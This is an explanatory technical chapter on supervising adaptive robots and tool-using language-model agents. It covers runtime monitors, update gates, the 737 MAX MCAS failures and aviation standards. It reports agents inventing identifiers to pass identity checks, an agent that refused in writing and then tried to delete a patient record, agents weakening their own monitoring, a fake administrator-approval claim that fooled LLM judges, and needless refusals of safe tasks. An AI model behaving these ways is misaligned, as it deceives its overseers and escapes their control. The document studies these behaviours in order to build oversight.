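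A long series of orders can reveal what someone wants even if some of the orders are wrong. Suppose a person chooses the wrong route on one trip in ten, and each mistake lowers the trip's value by 20. A robot that always obeys keeps losing an average of 2 per trip. A robot that learns can eventually correct all these mistakes. The more mistakes the person makes, the more the robot can eventually gain, although it also learns more slowly.

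The result can reverse if the robot's model leaves out something the person cares about. Suppose there are three routes, and the longer ones take proportionately more time and energy. The person orders the middle route because it avoids a school. A robot that considers only time and energy can't explain this order, because someone who disliked long trips would choose the shortest route and someone who liked them would choose the longest. The robot therefore treats the order as a mistake and drives past the school.

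In simulations by Milli and colleagues, robots that lacked relevant information disobeyed too often and could do worse than robots that always obeyed. Robots that considered irrelevant factors obeyed more than necessary but did better than robots that always obeyed. Milli and colleagues also tested a safeguard in which the robot obeys its first ten orders while checking whether each one fits its model. If they often don't, the robot keeps obeying. This improved results when information was missing and did no harm when none was missing.

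According to both papers, deference should depend on whether the person or the robot is more likely to be wrong. But the robot has to estimate this with the same model that may be faulty. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend that designers err on the side of obedience for now.

The case for obedience is strongest when someone orders a robot to stop and the possible harm can't be undone. With the figures from the start of this section, the robot should stop if there is more than a 0.6% chance that the order is right, so it should stop even if it calculates a 99% chance that the order is a mistake. The threshold is this low because a needless stop causes a short delay, while ignoring a correct order could kill someone. A robot that is 99.9% sure the order is a mistake would calculate that it should keep going, but its confidence may come from a model that leaves out the school. A fixed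 rule to obey every order to stop protects against that error, though it causes some needless stops.

This precautionary argument doesn't extend to every order. In an example from Milli and colleagues, a child accidentally switches a self-driving car to manual control, and obeying could cause irreversible harm. Likewise, a robot ordered to stop while crossing a tram line should get off the line first.

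### Looser gates for updates that engineers can undo

For an update, refusal usually costs a delay, while accepting a bad update costs whatever damage it does before engineers detect and remove it. Let p now be the chance that the candidate is bad, W the cost of delaying a good update for more tests, and B the total cost of releasing a bad one. If the extra tests would reveal a bad update, the gate should hold the candidate back when pB is greater than (1 − p)W, or

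p > W/(W + B).

Suppose another ten days of tests would delay a good update at a cost of 1,000. A bad update does 1,000 of damage a day, and restoring the incumbent costs 500. The threshold then depends heavily on how quickly the engineers notice the problem:

| Time to detect a bad update | Cost of releasing it | Hold the update if the chance that it is bad exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 1,500 | 40% |
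| 7 days | 7,500 | 12% |
| 30 days | 30,500 | 3% |

Good monitoring and a quick way to restore the old policy can therefore justify a much looser gate. But restoring the old policy doesn't undo what the new one has done. OpenAI replaced its flattering version of GPT-4o within days, but it couldn't take back the advice users had already received.

Some harm also takes a long time to detect. In the earlier example of a hundred delivery robots, an update raised injuries from about one a year to ten. If engineers needed to see three injuries before they suspected the update, they would wait about three and a half months on average. Releasing it to only ten robots wouldn't help, because the three injuries would then take about three years to occur, and three people would still be hurt. But a small release reduces harm when detection takes a fixed time, such as the wait for a monthly safety review.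 Engineers can also count near misses, which reveal a change sooner because they are more common than injuries.

A gate can therefore be fairly loose for an update that changes how the robot plans its delivery round, since the company will notice late parcels within a day and can compensate customers. It should be much stricter for an update that makes the robot brake later at crossings, even if restoring the old policy takes only a minute.

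## Overriding language-model agents that use tools

A language-model agent acts through *tools*, programs it calls to send an email, move money or run a database command. Each *tool call* is a structured request that names the tool and gives its inputs. A supervisor placed between the agent and its tools can therefore check every call before it takes effect.

Suppose a company's database is nearly full, and it asks an agent to delete the records of closed accounts. The agent searches the database, lists 5,000 accounts and proposes to delete all their records. The list mistakenly includes 40 accounts that are still open.

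### What carries over from control engineering

The layout is much the same as in simplex. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) cites simplex as a forerunner of its design. In that design, a separate layer checks what a robot's planning agent proposes and can interrupt the agent, undo its actions or call a person.

Blocking an action is easier in software than in a machine. Qin and colleagues point out that a denied software action leaves nothing physical behind, whereas a robot still has a position and may be pressing against something. If the supervisor blocks a database deletion, the database stays as it was. Unlike the supervisor of a falling F-16, it also usually has time to think, because the deletion can wait.

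Most of the mathematics doesn't carry over to language-model agents. Nobody has equations of motion for a company's database, staff and customers. The supervisor can't measure how close the agent is to causing harm, and one wrong character can turn a harmless command into a disastrous one. The supervisor usually has no proven fallback either. Doing nothing avoids the forbidden action, but it may leave a job half done.

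For a language-model agent that uses tools, the closest equivalent to a recoverable state is one that engineers can restore. Deleting data that has a good backup leaves the system in such a state, but sending an email to the wrong person does not.

### Seven possible responses

A supervisor can do more than allow or block a call. Each response except allowing it can leave the task in a worse state than finishing it would:

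| Response | In the example | How it can be worse than finishing |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | The agent deletes all 5,000 records | It can't, because this is finishing |
| Warn | The agent hears that some accounts may be open, and continues | The agent gives up halfway through a harmless job |
| Ask | The deletion waits for the user to confirm | The database fills up and stops before anyone answers |
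| Narrow the permission | The agent may delete only customers marked as closed | It can't delete their invoices, which now belong to nobody |
| Block | The deletion doesn't run | The agent had taken the website offline for the job, and it stays offline |
| Undo | The supervisor restores last night's backup | The restored copy lacks today's orders |
| Hand to a person | An engineer takes over | The engineer repeats a step that the agent had already completed |

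Much of this damage comes from interrupting steps that belong together, so intervening before the agent takes the website offline is safer than intervening between that step and the deletion. Database engineers can also group several changes into a *transaction*, which the database applies completely or not at all.

### Checking a call against written rules

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, present a small language for writing a supervisor's rules. One of their examples makes the agent ask its user before it sends money to anyone who isn't a verified family member. A rule for the database could have the same three parts:

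- **Trigger:** the agent is about to run a database command.
- **Check:** the command would delete at least one open account.
- **Enforce:** ask the user to confirm.

When the agent searches the database, the trigger applies but the check's condition is not met, so the search runs. When the agent proposes the deletion, the software looks up the 5,000 accounts, finds the 40 open ones and pauses to ask the user. If the user refuses, the deletion never runs. Instead of asking the user, a rule can stop the agent, carry out a substitute action such as making a backup, or have the language model re-examine its plan.

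In tests, AgentSpec prevented over 90% of unsafe code executions, all hazardous actions by simulated household robots and all traffic violations in a set of driving scenarios. Its rule checks took milliseconds. But a rule can only catch hazards its writer described. When OpenAI's o1 model wrote the rules for household robots, about 96% of the actions the rules flagged were hazardous, but the rules missed 29% of the hazards.

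### Predicting trouble before the agent proposes it

The rule above does nothing until the agent is about to delete something. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *ProbGuard*, try to intervene earlier by predicting where a run is heading. Their method has four steps:

1. Engineers choose yes-or-no facts that matter for safety, such as whether the agent has a list of records to delete and whether a backup exists. Each combination of answers is a state.
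2. They record many runs and count how often the agent moves from each state to each other state.
3. They turn the counts into probabilities. The result is a *Markov chain*, a model in which the next state depends only on the current one.
4. While the agent works, the monitor calculates the probability that the run will stay safe, and intervenes if this falls below a threshold.

Suppose the danger is a deletion without a backup. In 60 of 100 recorded runs, the agent made a backup before it compiled its list. In the other 40, it made a backup later in 30 and deleted the records without one in 10. At the start of a run, the chance of staying safe is therefore 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.9. Once the agent has a list but no backup, that chance is 0.75.

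With a threshold of 0.8, the monitor does nothing at the start but intervenes when the agent has a list and no backup, before it proposes any deletion. Three-quarters of these interventions are needless, because the agent would have made a backup anyway. This is a minor problem if the monitor only issues a reminder, but a serious one if it stops the job. With a threshold of 0.95, the monitor intervenes at the start of every run.

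A dangerous step that never appears in the recordings may still be possible, so ProbGuard adds a small constant to the count of every step that could happen. If none of the 40 runs had ended in an unprotected deletion, adding 1 to each of the two counts would make the estimated risk 1/42, or about 2.4%, instead of zero.

The researchers tested ProbGuard on simulated driving and household tasks, not databases. In the household tasks, prompting the agent to reconsider reduced unsafe behaviour by 65% and kept 80% of the task completions. Halting the agent reduced unsafe behaviour by 94%, but the agent completed fewer tasks than it did with prompting. In the driving tests, the monitor issued warnings up to 15.84 seconds in advance at a threshold that raised no false alarms.

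The monitor's probabilities describe the version of the agent that engineers recorded, so they can become outdated when an adaptive agent changes. For example, if an update teaches the agent to skip backups, the monitor will still estimate a 75% chance of safety until someone records new runs.

### What a gate can and cannot enforce

*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) identifies which rules a supervisor can enforce perfectly when it must decide before each irreversible action. Perfect enforcement lets no violation through and never alters a run that obeys the rule.

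Ray proves that this is possible only if every violation of the rule happens at a definite point and the supervisor can recognise that point from its memory and the facts it can check. For example, the supervisor could enforce a limit of 1,000 deletions a day or a ban on deletions after the user withdraws permission.

The supervisor can't enforce the rule that every payment must eventually be followed by a confirmation. If it allows the payment, the confirmation may never come, and nobody can take the payment back. If it blocks the payment, it may stop a run that would have obeyed the rule. The same problem arises if the agent has to log each deletion afterwards. Engineers can often avoid the problem by requiring the log entry first, since a supervisor can easily refuse any deletion that isn't already in the log.

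Some rules also depend on a judgement, such as whether an email contains private information. A language model can make that judgement but will sometimes be wrong. Ray shows that the available information determines the best possible trade-off between missed violations and needless blocks.

In practice, a supervisor set to miss few violations can block most harmless instructions too. Ray tested 23 language-model judges on 132 short instructions. With thresholds set to miss no more than 5% of violations, every judge blocked everything. When the limit was raised to 10%, one of the better judges missed 1% of violations but blocked 78% of harmless instructions. Adding a short false claim of administrator approval increased the share of missed violations by 20 to 60 percentage points for eight of eleven judges. These judges saw only the instruction, so a supervisor that can check who approved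 an action should do better.

Blocking also changes what the agent does next. Two agents can behave identically without a supervisor, but after a block, one may give up while the other tries a different violation. We therefore can't tell from recordings of unsupervised runs how well a supervisor will work.

Ray also ran an agent live, 949 times with each supervisor. A strict supervisor cut successful attacks from 45 to 4, but it blocked 78% of the agent's calls, and task success fell from 25.4% to 18.0%. A lighter supervisor blocked 12% of calls and cut successful attacks to 30, with task success at 24.3%. In a separate comparison on 389 tasks, 22 attacks that had failed without the lighter supervisor succeeded with it.

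### How often monitors object to harmless work

In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) ran recorded agent sessions through a *formal monitor*, which checks a sequence of events against rules written in logic. Their five general rules included one against irreversible actions without prior approval. The rules flagged 70.1% of successful attacks, but also 29.3% of harmless runs (36 of 123).

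*Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) is among the papers that have since cited the 29.3% figure for formal monitors. The original study's findings are narrower. Its recordings of harmless runs contained no approvals, so a rule against unapproved deletions flagged every deletion in them. The monitor flagged 79.2% of harmless banking runs, where moving money is normal, but only 11.1% of harmless travel runs. An approval in the record can also cause the monitor to miss an attack. In a different set of recordings, all of attacks, one agent searched a database, read a record, called a confirmation tool and then made a deletion. The confirmation satisfied the rule, so the monitor raised no alarm.

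The monitor also didn't block anything, so the study doesn't show how many tasks would have failed if it had. With only 123 harmless runs, the true rate for such tasks could plausibly be anywhere from 22% to 38%.

Recording more history would reduce false alarms, but an attacker may be able to forge that history. Kekatos and colleagues tried a simple rule that checked where the details of a payment had come from. One planted line of text defeated it in 94% to 99% of the runs it would otherwise have flagged. Tying the details to the lookup that produced them stopped this attack.

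*Tether* (2026) reports error rates for Auto Mode, a monitor that uses a language model to judge actions. If one run in 1,000 contained an attack, the published rates would give these results:

| Monitor | Attacks detected | Harmless runs flagged | Alarms that would be real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five general rules | 70.1% | 29.3% | 0.2% |
| Auto Mode, default settings | 91.6% | 9.7% | 0.9% |
| Auto Mode with the policy supplied | 89.2% | 3.5% | 2.5% |

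The studies used different tasks and attacks, so the table can't rank the monitors. Even in the best case, about 39 of every 40 alarms would be false. Whether to act on such an alarm depends on the threshold from the previous section, and asking for confirmation is much easier to justify than halting the agent. Kekatos and colleagues consider their general rules suitable for selecting runs for human review, not for blocking.

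*Tether* also notes that Auto Mode can give different verdicts on the same run, which makes its mistakes harder to find and fix. Eliminating false alarms can also mean missing most failures. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) describes a monitor for coding agents that raised no false alarms at its strictest setting but caught only 11.3% of failures.

### Acting on outdated information

An action can become unsafe after the agent reads a record but before it acts. For example, deleting a closed account becomes unsafe if the customer reopens it in the meantime, but not if someone only corrects its phone number.

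Zheng and colleagues compared guards against this problem on sixteen kinds of operation in PostgreSQL, a widely used database. They deliberately made changes just before the agent's action took effect, and also tried five hazards that the guards' written conditions didn't cover:

| The guard blocks the action if | Harmless changes that led to a block | Actions completed safely | Uncovered hazards stopped |
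|---|---|---|---|
| Anything in the system has changed | 100% | 29.0% | 3 of 5 |
| This record has changed | 80% | 38.1% | 3 of 5 |
| A condition for the action no longer holds | 0% | 74.4% | 0 of 5 |

All three guards stopped every unsafe change that the written conditions covered. The guard that checked conditions was clearly best on those cases, but it gave no protection against hazards the conditions left out. The cruder guards blocked some changes needlessly, but this gave some protection against those hazards.

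It also matters whether the software checks the conditions and makes the change in a single step. When these were separate steps, every harmful change that occurred between them got through. Guards that compare version numbers also need to keep their own record of what the agent read. When they relied on the number the agent supplied, 4.9% of decisions led to unsafe changes, because some models gave a wrong number that happened to match the new version.

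### Testing for the mildest response that works

*BLINDSPOT* (Asif, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to find the least restrictive response that is still sufficient. Engineers take a recorded run and restore the conversation and system state from just before the dangerous action. From there, they try each possible response and record whether it prevents the harm, how much of the task the agent can still complete and what resources the response uses. Of the responses that prevent the harm, they choose the one that uses the fewest resources.

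For the database, a warning fails if the agent deletes the open accounts anyway. Asking, blocking and narrowing the permission all save those accounts. Narrowing the permission to closed accounts is the best choice if the agent can still finish the job, because the legitimate work then gets done without delay.

Asif and colleagues present this test as a template and report no results from it. One attempt at each response would be weak evidence, because agents behave differently from run to run. When Asif and colleagues ran each test set-up once in their main experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol completed an unsafe action in 3% of set-ups. When they ran each set-up ten times, it did so at least once in 11% of them.

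They also pair dangerous tasks with *safe twins*, which are nearly identical but permitted. An agent might have to send a confidential report to an outsider in one version and to an authorised colleague in the other. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 4% of the dangerous versions but needlessly refused or restricted 16% of the safe ones. The figures for Llama-3.3-70B were 7% and 9%. These were the agents' own refusals, but the same pairs could also be used to detect a supervisor that looks safe only because it blocks nearly everything.

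### Why a block can help the agent finish

Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, studied a customer-service agent for a simulated airline. The agent's tools would carry out any properly written request, even one that broke the airline's policy. In 78% of the agent's failures, the final database was wrong even though no tool had reported an error.

Four short programs checked proposed changes against the airline's records. With these checks added, the task success rate of a GPT-4o mini agent rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, and from 30.8% to 43.1% in a second, larger set of runs.

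If the agent proposes to cancel a booking that doesn't qualify for cancellation, the check blocks the cancellation and returns the reason, so the agent can still look for a permitted alternative. Without the check, the booking would be cancelled and the task would fail, whatever the agent did next. Success rose from 13.8% to 33.1% on the 26 tasks where a check blocked something. On the other 24, the change was too small to distinguish from chance.

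Nearly all the benefit came from the cancellation check, which was right all 161 times it blocked a call. Another check was right only 5% of the time. The four checks also seemed to help the stronger GPT-5.2, whose success rate rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, but the researchers didn't repeat that experiment. In a retail test where the tools already refused forbidden requests, the checks added little.

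The explanation given with a block seems to affect whether an agent retries. Zheng and colleagues tested how four small language models responded to a block when no retry was safe. The models retried 48.2% of the time when they were told only that the record's version had changed and were shown a possibly outdated copy. Showing them the current record instead reduced this to 26.6%. Adding that a condition had failed reduced it to 5.2%, and naming the condition reduced it to 1.6%.

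### Why a block may not be enough

In *The Verifier Tax*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) had much less success with similar airline and retail tasks. Their supervisor was the same language model as the agent, with different instructions. It intervened in up to 94% of runs, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks without a violation. After a block, the agents completed at most 21% of tasks, and almost none in the harder retail cases. They often invented customer identifiers to get past identity checks. The agents with extra planning and checking used 2.0 to 2.8 times as much text as the basic ones.

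The supervisor was weaker than it sounds because, after three rejections in a row, the system accepted the agent's last proposal so that the run could continue. Sah and colleagues counted any resulting violations as unsafe, but handing the task to a person at that point would have prevented them.

The two studies also measured success differently. Reddy and colleagues counted a task as successful if the final database was right, while Sah and colleagues also required the agent to follow every procedure. And a program that looks up whether a booking qualifies for cancellation is more dependable than a small language model's judgment. In the systematic review *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) give Sah and colleagues' finding their lowest certainty rating because it rests on one study that nobody has repeated.

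Even so, the low recovery rates point to a difference from simplex. When a supervisor overrides a robot, a tested braking program takes over, but after it blocks a tool call, the agent that proposed the call usually has to work out what to do next.

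## When the supervisor is wrong, and how to test for it

A tested braking program protects a robot only if the supervisor calls on it in time. The supervisor has its own sensors, model and software, and any of them can fail. For a delivery robot, the main failures look like this:

| Failure | Example | Error it produces | Sign in the logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty sensor | The distance sensor reads 3 metres too short or too long | Over-intervention if too short, under-intervention if too long | Readings disagree with another sensor, often on one robot after a repair |
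| Wrong model | The brakes are weaker than the supervisor assumes | Under-intervention | Stops take longer than predicted |
| Missing rule | No rule covers a dog lead stretched across the pavement | Under-intervention | Nothing unusual |
| Outdated fallback | The robot brakes and waits where a new tram line now runs | Under-intervention | A correct stop, followed by an accident |
| Late decision | A busy computer takes 0.3 seconds over a check instead of 0.1 | Under-intervention | A growing delay between measurement and command |
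| Shared fault | Agent and supervisor use the same camera, which can't detect glass | Under-intervention | Both record a clear path until the impact |

The outdated fallback is a case of under-intervention because the supervisor let the robot onto the tracks, where stopping no longer keeps it safe. A wrong model can also err towards caution, as robust shields do by design, and cause needless overrides.

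Missing rules and shared faults are the hardest to find, because the supervisor's log of a harmful trip looks just like its log of a safe one. To find them, engineers need records from other sources, such as complaints, injury reports and repair bills.

Some sensor faults are easier to catch because they contradict physics. A robot that can accelerate at most 3 metres per second squared can't go from 2 to 8 metres per second in a tenth of a second. A constant error passes this test, so the supervisor needs a second measurement. Comparing two sensors can show that one is wrong but not which one, so the supervisor also needs a safe response when it can't tell, such as slowing down. In their proposal for cars and drones, Zheng and colleagues recommend that components report "unknown" when their assumptions fail. Otherwise sensor noise and unfamiliar conditions distort the information about the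 world that the monitors rely on.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX had an automatic layer called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). Boeing added it because larger engines changed how the aircraft handled at a high *angle of attack*, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If a sensor measured a high angle while the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps up, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the large movable surface at the tail, to push the nose down. MCAS could act against the pilots' commands, as a supervisor can act against an agent's.

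On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 left Jakarta with a left-hand sensor that read about 21 degrees too high. Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee (2019) traced the error to an earlier repair. The pilots were right to keep the nose up, but MCAS pushed it down more than 20 times. The captain countered this for several minutes with the electric trim switches, which also move the stabiliser. After he handed control to the first officer, the corrections became too small, and the aircraft dived into the sea, killing all 189 people on board.

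This false alarm was dangerous partly because MCAS was designed to use only one of the aircraft's two sensors at a time. Comparing them would have exposed the fault.

MCAS could also activate repeatedly, moving the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees in about nine seconds each time. When the pilots trimmed the nose back up, they reset MCAS, which could act again five seconds after they released the switch. If a pilot undid only 1.5 degrees of a full 2.5-degree movement each time, the stabiliser would be 4 degrees out of position after four rounds.

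Finally, MCAS had too much authority. Boeing first limited it to moving the stabiliser 0.6 degrees per activation, but raised the limit to 2.5 degrees during development so that MCAS would work at low speeds. Once the stabiliser was far enough out of position, the pilots could no longer hold the nose up by pulling on the control column.

Boeing's safety assessment relied on pilots to recognise and correct an unwanted activation within seconds. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process and the Effects of Multiple Alerts and Indications on Pilot Performance* (US National Transportation Safety Board, 2019) examined this assumption. Boeing's simulator tests moved the stabiliser without simulating the false sensor reading that would have caused the movement, so the test pilots never faced the stall warning and the speed and altitude alerts that the Lion Air crew did. Pilots could save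 the aircraft by cutting power to the stabiliser motor, as the crew on the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight had done when the same fault occurred. But the X-15-3 accident had already shown that a safeguard is unreliable if it depends on a busy pilot finding the right switch.

On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed after another false reading, killing 157 people. This time the left sensor jumped to about 75 degrees within a second, while the right one stayed near 15. A check for impossible jumps could have caught this fault, but not Lion Air's constant error. The pilots did cut the power, but couldn't trim the aircraft by hand at such high speed. They restored the power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. Ethiopia's accident investigators blamed MCAS in their final report (2022). The NTSB agreed about MCAS, but argued that the crew's use of trim and engine thrust had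 also contributed.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, described the redesign in *Summary of the FAA's Review of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). MCAS now compares the readings from both sensors and stays off for the rest of the flight if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. It activates only once each time the angle becomes too high, and pilots can always overcome it with the control column. The aircraft loses MCAS's protection when a sensor fails, but pilots can fly it safely without MCAS. Auto GCAS also does nothing when it detects unreliable inputs.

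### Keeping the supervisor out of the agent's reach

Like an update gate, a supervisor needs protection from the agent it checks. If a delivery robot's software can change the distance at which the supervisor brakes, learning will tend to shorten that distance, because braking later means fewer stops and faster deliveries. This can happen without the agent intending to escape control. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that some of its agents had weakened their own monitoring.

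The agent should therefore have no control over the supervisor's settings, logs or power supply, and a software agent's supervisor should run under a separate account.

The agent can also mislead a supervisor through the information it supplies. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, 2026) describes a language-model agent that a user told to delete a patient's record "just for fun". The agent refused in writing, calling the act unethical and illegal, but then repeatedly read the patient database and finally tried to run code to delete the record. A supervisor that relied on the written refusal would have missed the attempt, so a supervisor has to check the agent's tool calls.

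Even an agent that can't touch or mislead its supervisor may share its weaknesses. Suppose the agent and the supervisor each miss 1% of hazards. If their failures are independent, both miss the same hazard once in 10,000 times. But if a tenth of the agent's misses are due to low sun that also blinds the supervisor, the joint rate is

0.01 × (0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.01) = 0.00109,

or about once in 920. Giving the supervisor a different kind of sensor, such as radar, could therefore help more than making its existing software more accurate.

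### Testing from the simulator to the street

Engineers can start with *fault injection*, deliberately causing faults in a simulator or on a closed track. They weaken the brakes, crash the supervisor's own computer, and make each sensor freeze, drift, drop out or report late. They should do this both when the robot is in danger and when it isn't, since the same fault can cause either kind of error. They should also inject the cause of a failure, not just its effect. Boeing's tests moved the stabiliser but left out the faulty sensor, so they missed how confusing the real failure would be. If the design relies on a person to step in, the test has to include that person.

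Engineers should then test the supervisor near its switching boundary, because ordinary driving may rarely take the robot there. In the earlier example, a robot moving at 10 metres per second had to brake when an obstacle was less than about 11.6 metres away. At 12 metres, the supervisor still lets it accelerate for a tenth of a second. If its brakes provide 4 metres per second squared instead of 5, it hits the obstacle at about 4.3 metres per second. A test that started at 20 metres with gentle commands might never produce this collision. Engineers should also hold the robot close to the boundary and count how often control switches back and forth.

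In a *silent trial*, the supervisor runs on the real machine and logs each override it would have made, but has no control. Engineers can then see what happened without each override. A safety driver, an older supervisor or another backup has to prevent accidents. The log is most reliable for the first override of a trip, because a real override would have changed what followed.

Yu and colleagues used a similar approach with software agents. Their checks tagged obviously destructive code in the log without stopping it. The researchers later ran a proposed supervisor on the recorded failures, and it caught the observed violations without raising a false alarm on harmless cases. However, the study had only four tasks, and only one was harmless (calculating an average profit from a file), so it is weak evidence that the supervisor would not interfere with ordinary work.

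After an override, nobody sees what the agent's proposed action would have done. Engineers can save the state at each override and replay it in a simulator, perhaps 100 times with pedestrians moving differently. In each replay, they let the proposed action go ahead but leave the supervisor on afterwards. If later overrides still prevent every accident, the original override came too early. If five of the 100 replays end in an accident, the original override prevented an average of 0.05 accidents.

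The simulator should not use the supervisor's own model. If that model assumes the pavement is always dry, the replay will too, and it will confirm the supervisor's decision. Engineers can check the simulator by repeating some of the replays on a track.

### Four measures to report together

The *violation rate* is how often the system breaks a safety rule, and the *override rate* is how often the supervisor steps in. Engineers should also report the share of overrides that were needed, and the *task loss*, which is how much less work the agent gets done than it would without the supervisor. Suppose they test three supervisors with the same robots for 10,000 hours each:

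| Supervisor | Violations | Overrides | Overrides that were needed | Task loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 0 | – | 0% |
| A | 2 | 60 | 30% | 1% |
| B | 2 | 1,800 | 1% | 25% |
| C | 15 | 5 | 100% | 0% |

Supervisors A and B look equally good if the engineers report only violations, although B makes 30 times as many overrides. C looks best if they report only the share of overrides that were needed, but it misses three-quarters of the hazards. A is clearly the best choice, but the engineers need at least two of the measures to see that.

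The measures also help track a supervisor over time. If the override rate falls and the violation rate stays low, the agent has probably improved. If overrides fall while violations rise, the supervisor may have a faulty sensor or a model that no longer fits. The share of overrides that were needed should be estimated from replays or a silent trial, because a supervisor that judges its own overrides will tend to approve them.

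### How many hours without an accident are enough

Suppose accidents happen at random at a constant rate of λ per hour. The chance of none in T hours is e^(−λT). To support a claim that the rate is below λ with 95% confidence, engineers need enough accident-free hours that a system with that rate would have had at least one accident 95% of the time:

e^(−λT) = 0.05, so T = ln(20)/λ ≈ 3/λ.

Supporting a claim of at most one serious injury in 100,000 hours takes about 300,000 hours of testing with no serious injuries. A hundred robots that each work eight hours a day would need just over a year to complete this. If one serious injury occurs during the test, the robots need about 474,000 hours in total.

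This method becomes impractical for very safe systems. Hobbs and colleagues note that commercial aviation treats a failure as "extremely improbable" only if it occurs no more than once in a billion flight hours. Demonstrating that rate directly would take three billion hours without a failure. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need 1,000 years to accumulate that many hours.

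An adaptive agent makes the problem worse, because accident-free hours are evidence only about the policy that was running at the time. If the robots receive a new policy every month, the fleet logs only about 24,000 hours on each version. That is enough to support a claim that the injury rate is at most one per 8,000 hours, however many years the fleet has been running.

Testing the supervisor separately takes much less time. Suppose the agent proposes a dangerous action once every 1,000 hours. If the supervisor misses 1% of these, there is one accident every 100,000 hours. About 300 simulated emergencies without a miss would support the 1% figure, and about 3,000 would support 0.1%. But the simulated emergencies have to resemble real ones, and an update to the agent can change how often emergencies occur and what kind they are. If a new policy makes dangerous proposals ten times as often,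 accidents become ten times as common even if the supervisor still misses only 1% of them.

### The ASTM F3269 standard

ASTM International, an organisation that publishes technical standards, has turned this design into written requirements. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), known as F3269, replaced a version from 2017. It is mainly for drones, but designers may also apply it to aircraft with pilots. It calls the arrangement *run-time assurance* and divides it into five parts:

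| Part | What it does |
|---|---|
| Complex function | Normally controls the aircraft, but lacks the usual proof of safety (the agent) |
| Input manager | Checks the data before the other safety parts use them |
| Safety monitor | Decides when to take control away from the complex function |
| Switch | Passes on the command from whichever source the monitor has chosen |
| Recovery function | Keeps the aircraft safe (the fallback) |

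The designer sets an outer limit that the aircraft must never cross and an earlier threshold at which the fallback takes over. The aircraft may stay between the two indefinitely with the fallback in control, but crossing the outer limit counts as a failure of the whole safety system.

ASTM also requires designers to work out the system's *coverage*. They find all the conditions in which at least one monitor can detect trouble, then all those in which at least one fallback can deal with it. Only conditions on both lists count as covered. If a drone's monitor works in rain but its fallback doesn't, the drone must not rely on the system in rain. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, who helped draft the standard, explain in *ASTM F3269* that designers can either close such a gap with a new monitor or fallback, or forbid operation in those conditions.

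The safety parts must meet the level of assurance that the task demands. Nagarajan and colleagues explain that if a task would normally require software of the highest safety grade, the supervisor needs that grade even though the agent doesn't have it. They also insist on protecting the monitor from corruption by unchecked data. At the time, the standard's drafters were still debating whether the agent's output should pass through the input manager before reaching the monitor. The published standard requires this wherever the monitor observes the agent directly.

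To address other failures described above, designers must also check all data for consistency, measure every delay from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery, prevent harmful jolts when control switches, and detect failures in the safety parts themselves. The rules on over-intervention are weaker. ASTM only recommends avoiding frequent switching and keeping false alarms to an acceptable rate, which the designer chooses. A supervisor like B in the earlier table could therefore meet the mandatory requirements.

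The standard is meant to let designers upgrade an agent after certification with as little new approval work as possible, which is its most useful feature for an adaptive agent. One of its appendices covers a drone with an adaptive neural-network controller. But following the standard doesn't by itself give anyone permission to fly, because regulators decide what evidence to accept.

### Where aviation regulators stand

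The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (July 2024) distinguishes *learned* AI from *learning* AI. Learned AI stays fixed while it operates. Its designers may retrain it on flight data, but each new version has to go through safety assurance. Learning AI keeps changing in service, so nobody can approve every version, and the assurance has to cover the learning process. The FAA gives learning AI a lower priority and expected it to remain at an early research stage for more than three years. A delivery drone that receives a tested policy each month is therefore much closer to approval than one that learns in flight.

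The FAA also treats run-time assurance as a research subject with three open questions: whether the designers built the monitoring model correctly, how confident anyone can be in the fallback, and why a fallback that guarantees safety shouldn't do the whole job. The usual answer to the last question is that the fallback performs worse than the agent. That answer is convincing only if the supervisor leaves the agent in control often enough to make a difference, and the supervisor on Jäger and colleagues' robot didn't do so on the track with square corners.

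More recent work hasn't settled these questions. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026) concludes that safety frameworks and certification still need significant advances. It is the final report of a three-year project that assessed run-time assurance and other methods.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is further along in writing rules for AI in general. In November 2025, it proposed detailed specifications for systems that assist people or work with them. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, public comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had not yet responded to them in September. A second proposal will apply the general rules to particular parts of aviation.

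EASA (2026), in a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, also describes draft guidance from June on more advanced automation, where a person may have little or no chance to intervene in real time. AVweb reports that the guidance extends to reinforcement learning. EASA warns that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough, and tells regulators to ask whether people could realistically do what is expected of them in abnormal conditions. Boeing's assumption about how quickly pilots would respond to MCAS would have failed that test.

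Industry standards for machine learning in aircraft are also unfinished for adaptive agents. Two standards bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE, have been writing a joint standard called ARP6983/ED-324. A list of EUROCAE projects gives June 2027 as the target date for a separate study of what that standard leaves out about reinforcement learning.
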